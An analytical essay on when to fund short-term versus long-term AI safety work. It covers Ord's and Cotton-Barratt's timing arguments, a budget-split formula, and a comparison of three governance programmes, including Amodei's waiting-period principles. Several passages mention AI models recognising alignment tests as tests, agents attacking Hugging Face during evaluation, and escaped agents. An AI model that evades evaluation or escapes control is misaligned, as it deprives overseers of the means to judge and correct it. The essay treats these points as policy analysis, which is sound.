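The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compared doing the same work early or late. Early work suffers from what he calls nearsightedness, because someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was larger or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

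Other kinds of work gain from an early start. A change of direction does more good the sooner people make it, and early training is useful for more years. Recruits bring in further recruits, so Ord suggested that one early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least certain how much this ordering mattered, because the examples he knew from business had lead times of a couple of years at most.

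Ord recommended spending the next decade mainly on groundwork, such as recruiting and choosing priorities, and doing more specific research after that. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The decade of groundwork ended in 2024, so by his reasoning even someone who still expects advanced AI in 2040 should now be moving towards specific research.

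*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do some specific research early in any case. If advanced AI is five years away, almost all the work on its safety will fall to people already in the field, whereas many more people will have time to contribute if it is fifty years away. If extra work brings diminishing returns, one more researcher therefore adds more if AI arrives early.

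For problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of success to rise with the logarithm of the work done. If a problem might take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely, then going from 10 to 100 researcher-years adds a one in three chance of solving it. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the same chance but takes a hundred times as much work. The value of one more unit of work is therefore inversely proportional to the total already done.

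He used this to compare work for AI that comes "soon" (within 20 years) with work for AI that comes "later" (in the five decades after that):

value of soon work / value of later work = (*p*ₛ / *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ / *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ / *r*ₛ)

Here *p* is the chance of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work it will eventually receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Their product is 3.3, so on these estimates work for the soon case was worth about three times as much, even though the researchers thought that case much less likely.

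A different model, in which work done now attracts more work later, reversed the result and made later work about 50% more valuable than earlier work. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions. Estimates of the ratio of total work also ranged from 1.4 to 30, enough to move the first model's result from about 0.5 to 10. The models are therefore too uncertain to show which work is more valuable, but they support his more modest conclusion that neither is hundreds of times as valuable as the other.

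### A simple rule for dividing a budget

The same assumption about returns gives a rule for dividing a fixed budget. Suppose a funder spends a share *x* on short-term work, which improves rules and safeguards for current systems, and the rest on long-term work. Let *p* be the chance that advanced AI comes soon, before long-term research has produced anything usable. If it does, only short-term work helps. If advanced AI comes later, long-term work counts in full and each dollar of short-term work is worth *c* dollars of long-term work, where *c* is the carry-over.

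If success matters equally in both cases, the expected value is:

*p* ln(*x*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x* + *cx*)

The best split is the one at which moving another dollar in either direction gains nothing:

*p* / *x* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / (1 − (1 − *c*)*x*), so *x* = *p* / (1 − *c*)

If the result is more than 1, the whole budget goes to short-term work.

| Chance that advanced AI comes soon | No carry-over | *c* = 0.25 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.75 |
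|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 10% | 13% | 20% | 40% |
| **30%** | 30% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| **50%** | 50% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

With a 30% chance of early arrival, short-term work should get 30% of the budget if none of its value carries over to a late arrival, and 60% if half does. Carry-over raises the share because short-term work then helps whether arrival is early or late, while long-term work helps only if it is late.

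Short-term safeguards would probably also lose some of their value against advanced AI if it came soon. Under logarithmic returns, this doesn't change the best split. If every dollar of short-term work becomes half as useful in the early case, the expected value falls by the same amount however the funder divides the money.

The value of *c* also differs greatly between measures. Weight security probably carries over much better than tests of a model's behaviour, so a funder should estimate *c* for each measure separately. The funder might then spend more on both security and long-term research, and less on tests that a future model will recognise as tests.

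### What would change the answer

The rule is only an illustration. Nobody has measured *c*, and forecasters disagree widely about *p*.

The two cases may also offer different opportunities to do good. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its authors describe as a rough research note, recommends weighing each scenario by both its probability and its "leverage", meaning the expected impact of a given strategy if that scenario occurs. If success in the early case matters *s* times as much as in the later one, the funder should replace *p* in the rule with:

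*sp* / (*sp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 30% and *c* at 0.5, the short-term share rises from 60% to 92% if the early case matters twice as much, and falls to 35% if it matters half as much. The early case could plausibly matter more because fewer people would be ready for it, or less if a funder had too little time to change the outcome.

Long-term research may need an early start because its stages must follow one another. If starting now doubles the value of each dollar spent on it, the carry-over of short-term work, measured against that research, falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the short-term share falls from 60% to 40%. Nearsightedness has the opposite effect. If half of the long-term research done now will turn out to address the wrong problem, short-term work is worth as much as long-term research in the later case, and the short-term share under the rule rises to 100%.

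A funder should be wary of following the rule that far. A laboratory that loses its funding for three years also loses its staff, and new money can't immediately replace them. The forum post *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* similarly notes that some work for a later arrival of AI costs more if delayed. But it adds that research aimed at an early arrival builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI comes later.

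The rule applies to all funders' combined spending. Suppose the world spends $80 million on short-term work and $20 million on long-term work, and a new funder arrives with $20 million. If the best short-term share is 60%, short-term work should get $72 million of the new $120 million total. It already gets $80 million, so the new funder should give everything to long-term work.

The chance of early arrival, *p*, can also change. If governments slowed development enough to reduce it from 30% to 20%, the short-term share of effort would fall from 60% to 40%, assuming the same carry-over.

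In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord warns against planning around a single date. His median estimate for the arrival of AI that transforms the world is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect would keep about 80% of the value its author would otherwise expect. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

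Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that need five years or more, such as training students or founding a research field. In a later interview with Wiblin, he accepted that work for an early arrival has special advantages, because it is more concrete and fewer people do it. These views are compatible, because a ministry with no plan for 2028 would improve by preparing for an early arrival, even if a safety group with no plan for 2035 would improve by taking on longer projects.

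### Three published programmes

Three programmes combine short-term measures with preparation for more capable systems. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in May 2024 by a group of 25 researchers, proposed a safety budget and a set of government powers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, followed in November 2026. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published the newest programme, a set of principles for legislation, along with steps that Anthropic had taken on its own.

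| | Bengio and colleagues | World Internet Conference | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it would do now** | Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety, require incident reports and give auditors deep access | Respond quickly to spreading harms and share reports of incidents | Require risk assessments, tests and evaluators inside companies |
| **What it prepares** | Powers to license, restrict and halt development | Joint testing, verification and emergency exercises | An agency that can block training, internal use or release |
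| **What triggers the next step** | Capability milestones, without values | A change in urgency or likely consequences, without values | The end of a training run, and capability thresholds without values |
| **Who can enforce it** | Governments that acquire the powers, but nobody for the budget | Nobody, unless a country adopts it | A regulator if Congress passes a law, and Anthropic's managers until then |
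| **What it neglects** | Details of how to deal with present harms | A body with the power to make a developer stop | Everyday harms, and the chance that safety will take decades |

### A third of the budget

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

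It is hard to check whether a company has met the target, because the eligible research is so broad. It ranges from finding ways to reflect the values of different populations to studying systems that seize control of their own reward signals. A company could meet the target entirely with work on its existing products, and could try to count the computing it spends on monitoring them.

The proposal also leaves open how to divide spending between short-term and long-term work. A company with a research budget of $9 billion would be expected to spend $3 billion on safety. If advanced AI has a 30% chance of coming soon, the simple rule would assign $1.8 billion of that to short-term work when half its value carries over, but only $0.9 billion when none does. The EU's AI Act and the three American state laws don't require a minimum safety budget, so a company could ignore the target without breaking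 the law.

The governance half of the proposal is more precise about how the present and future are linked. Bengio and colleagues want policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. They do not specify the capabilities or who would measure them. Until regulations are complete, they want companies to publish detailed if-then commitments and let independent reviewers examine them.

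They also want developers to make safety cases. These would tighten the rules as models improve without anyone having to choose a capability threshold, although governments would still set the acceptable level of risk. A developer can easily argue that a model is safe if it can't write working software, let alone attack a power station, but needs more evidence for a more capable model. A minister who expects slow progress can therefore accept the requirement, because developers can meet it with little effort while models remain limited.

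Legislators have since adopted parts of the programme, including incident reporting and, in two of the three states, new whistleblower protections. They have not adopted the deepest form of inspection. Bengio and colleagues would give external auditors access from the start of development, letting them work on site, study a model's internals and fine-tune it. The Illinois audit requires far less access. Governments have also created few of the strongest powers, which include limiting AI's autonomy in important social roles and requiring security that can withstand state-backed hackers.

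Bengio and his co-authors say that present and emerging risks share causes and solutions, and they count discrimination and misinformation as harms that are already evident. But their paper contains little about compensating someone whom a biased system has turned down for a job, beyond making developers liable for foreseeable harm. It is strongest as a plan for governments to acquire powers before they need them. If safety remains too difficult, the researchers think governments would need to fall back on "extreme governance measures" to stop companies from cutting corners.

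### Urgency and consequence

The two leaders of the World Internet Conference's programme are Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in 2019 that the split between near- and long-term concerns was a mistake. Contributors came from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, but the list includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The writing group says that its views don't represent any country, and it leaves out military uses of AI.

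The group sorts situations by urgency and potential consequences instead of by date. Urgency depends on whether harm is already happening, how fast it can spread and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The table shows the four resulting priorities, with an example of each.

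| | Local effects that people can correct | Widespread effects that are hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Rapid response: criminals use cloned voices to break into accounts | Safeguards before deployment: a model could help many people make a weapon |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management: an office assistant misfiles invoices | Long-term monitoring: students learn less because an AI tutor gives them the answers |

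The voice cloning and tutor examples come from evidence that the World Internet Conference cites. Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded campaigns that use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, a tutoring tool that could give direct answers improved the practice scores of students who used it. When the researchers took the tool away, these students scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used it.

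The grid improves on a single scale from near to far. A loss-of-control risk can be urgent before it has hurt anyone if people would have only hours to respond. The damage from a tutoring tool can be serious without being urgent, because schools have time to adjust. A situation's place on the grid can also change, so the group wants regular reviews. A hacking ability seen only in controlled tests could become urgent once ordinary criminals have it.

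But the grid has no way to show uncertainty about whether a risk is real. Two officials who disagree about whether AI could escape human control will put that risk in different boxes, and because the group sets no numerical thresholds, neither can show that the other is wrong.

Records of past harm could also draw attention towards familiar problems. The OECD's monitor of media reports lists about 4,600 AI incidents and hazards for 2025 and more than that for the first eight months of 2026, though the World Internet Conference acknowledges that changes in reporting can affect the totals. A catastrophe that has never happened has no records, so an official who judged urgency by the count alone would never rank it first.

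#### Where countries are unprepared

The group also used public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared. It counted how many had "relatively stable arrangements" for each of 22 indicators.

| Capacity | Countries with stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Exchanging risk information and running exercises across borders | 7 |
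| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risk, limiting permissions and controlling deployment | 5 |

Countries are therefore better at writing standards and watching for danger than at acting on it. Controls on deployment are among the rarest measures, although they matter most for irreversible harms. But the assessment counts published laws, bodies and reports, so it may miss confidential preparations and count emergency plans that nobody has practised.

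The World Internet Conference proposes to close these gaps through shared methods. Countries would begin by comparing how they test models, and might later accept one another's results. They would report incidents using common fields and name specialist contacts for emergencies. They would also hold joint exercises, modelled on the multinational disease outbreak simulation that the World Health Organization ran in April 2026. Verification would have three levels: checking a company's records, testing how its systems behave and, eventually, using technical tools such as proofs of what its hardware has run.

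All of these would be useful now and later, since a contact who handles a fraud case this year could handle an escaped agent next year. But the programme depends on cooperation throughout. It recommends caution in research that could lead to superintelligence "until adequate safety and controllability have been established", but doesn't say who would decide when this had happened or who would stop a developer who disagreed. Its main safeguards for severe risks are evaluation before deployment and ways to take over, roll back or shut down a system afterwards. Both might come too late, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while being evaluated.

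### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's plan concentrates on that gap. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI set out the five principles he wants in a law for frontier companies:

- **Risk assessments:** companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed third parties test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national-security risks, and regulators can block models that pose an unacceptable risk
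- **Embedded evaluators:** outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's
- **A waiting period:** a much more capable model may not help to improve the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work, and a qualified agency can extend the wait
- **Pacing:** an agency blocks models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a ceiling on computing power, but he does not say where to set them and would leave that to an agency such as CAISI. He also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from being sued for negligence.

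#### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wants to use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

In recent months Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). According to Mynavi News, it is now moving more than 100 others. These transfers both strengthen safety and slow capability development. Their relative size is hard to judge without knowing how many people remain on the original teams.

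The company must now train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with strictly limited access. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. That figure means little unless we know how serious the problems were, though it does suggest that a company already known for caution had a lot to fix.

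Finally, Anthropic is trying out a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research to make the next generation more capable. During those 14 days, it may use the model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

Diario TI reports that Amodei presents all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. A six-week delay matters because, by his account, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller research projects continue during the delay, so the model that Anthropic starts in January may benefit from six more weeks of ideas. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the company had also just released new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and had its stock-market debut the same month. Shareholders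 may now also object to a longer delay.

#### What a waiting period achieves

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with its predecessor. During a wait of *w* days, researchers using the older model complete only *w*/*s* days' worth of the faster work, so the wait delays the next model by:

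*w*(1 − 1/*s*)

| How much faster research goes with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from 60 days | Delay from 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.2 times** | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| **2 times** | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| **10 times** | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule slows development only slightly while AI is a modest help to researchers, and slows it more as AI takes over their work. If a company depended entirely on its newest model to build the next, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26, which would leave people very little time to understand each one.

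A company could weaken the rule by training a series of models, none of them "much more capable" than the one before. A regulator could prevent this by measuring the total gain in capability since the last model that completed a wait. The exception for safety work is harder to police, because a model that repairs faulty training tasks makes its successor more honest but probably also more capable.

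#### Too weak, or too powerful

Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that they would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. Major developers already test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He also thinks any company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed nothing. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separately. This shows how easily a legal document can come to differ from the one that guides decisions, though not that Anthropic hid anything. Amodei would presumably answer that a regulator with the power to block a model could give a bad result serious consequences, if it was willing to use that power.

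Some opponents think power is the main danger. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which mocks the plan, reports the objections of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will let those companies write the rules and keep others out.

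The point about officials is serious, since Winter and Bullock say the US government has already misused emergency powers against Anthropic. Amodei calls for clear procedures before a regulator blocks a model, and a quick court hearing would also help. Le Pogam's point about competition is weaker, because the rules exempt smaller companies. But large companies could still influence which capabilities the agency measures and where it sets the thresholds.

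Satisfying one group of critics makes the plan worse for the other. If an agency could block a model on suspicion, companies would find it harder to evade, but a hostile government could abuse it more easily. Requiring the agency to prove danger in court first would reduce the risk of abuse, but it might then act too late.

Companies that do not join in are also a problem. Freedom Bunker points out that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Luisa Rodriguez says a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to such rivals. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough and wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation. Until Congress acts, nobody outside Anthropic can make the company keep even its 14-day wait.

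Of the three plans, Amodei's is the most detailed about the next few generations of models. It offers little to people harmed in ordinary ways by today's AI, apart from the right to sue. It also assumes that developers can solve the main safety problems while they continue to build. If alignment takes decades, a 90-day wait is too short, and the agency would have to keep extending it, which would amount to the halt that Amodei rejects.

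### How the programmes would handle two events

Suppose that in March 2027 a company finishes training a model that can do most of the company's research without help. Tests of the model's alignment are inconclusive, because it keeps recognising them as tests. The company wants the model to start building its successor.

Under the 2024 proposal, the company would have to make a safety case before going ahead. Inconclusive tests would not be enough, so the company would have to wait for better evidence, however long that took. Under the World Internet Conference's grid, the case would count as urgent and hard to reverse, and the company would be advised to be cautious but could ignore the advice. Amodei's law would require a risk assessment before internal use and a wait of 60 to 90 days. A regulator could extend the wait or block the model.

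The tests might still be inconclusive after 90 days. If the regulator had to justify each extension, that uncertainty would favour the company. Requiring a safety case would instead favour waiting, which is safer but could keep a harmless and valuable model out of use for years. Amodei's pacing principle could have the same effect if the agency decided that inconclusive tests did not count as a matching improvement in safety.

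A sudden wave of fraud with cloned voices would reverse the ranking. The World Internet Conference's programme offers the most practical help, because platforms would share reports of similar cases, warn likely targets and give victims a way to seek redress. Bengio and colleagues would make developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented, while Amodei would keep existing liability for carelessness. Both approaches would help some victims recover money after a long court case but would do little to stop the calls right away.
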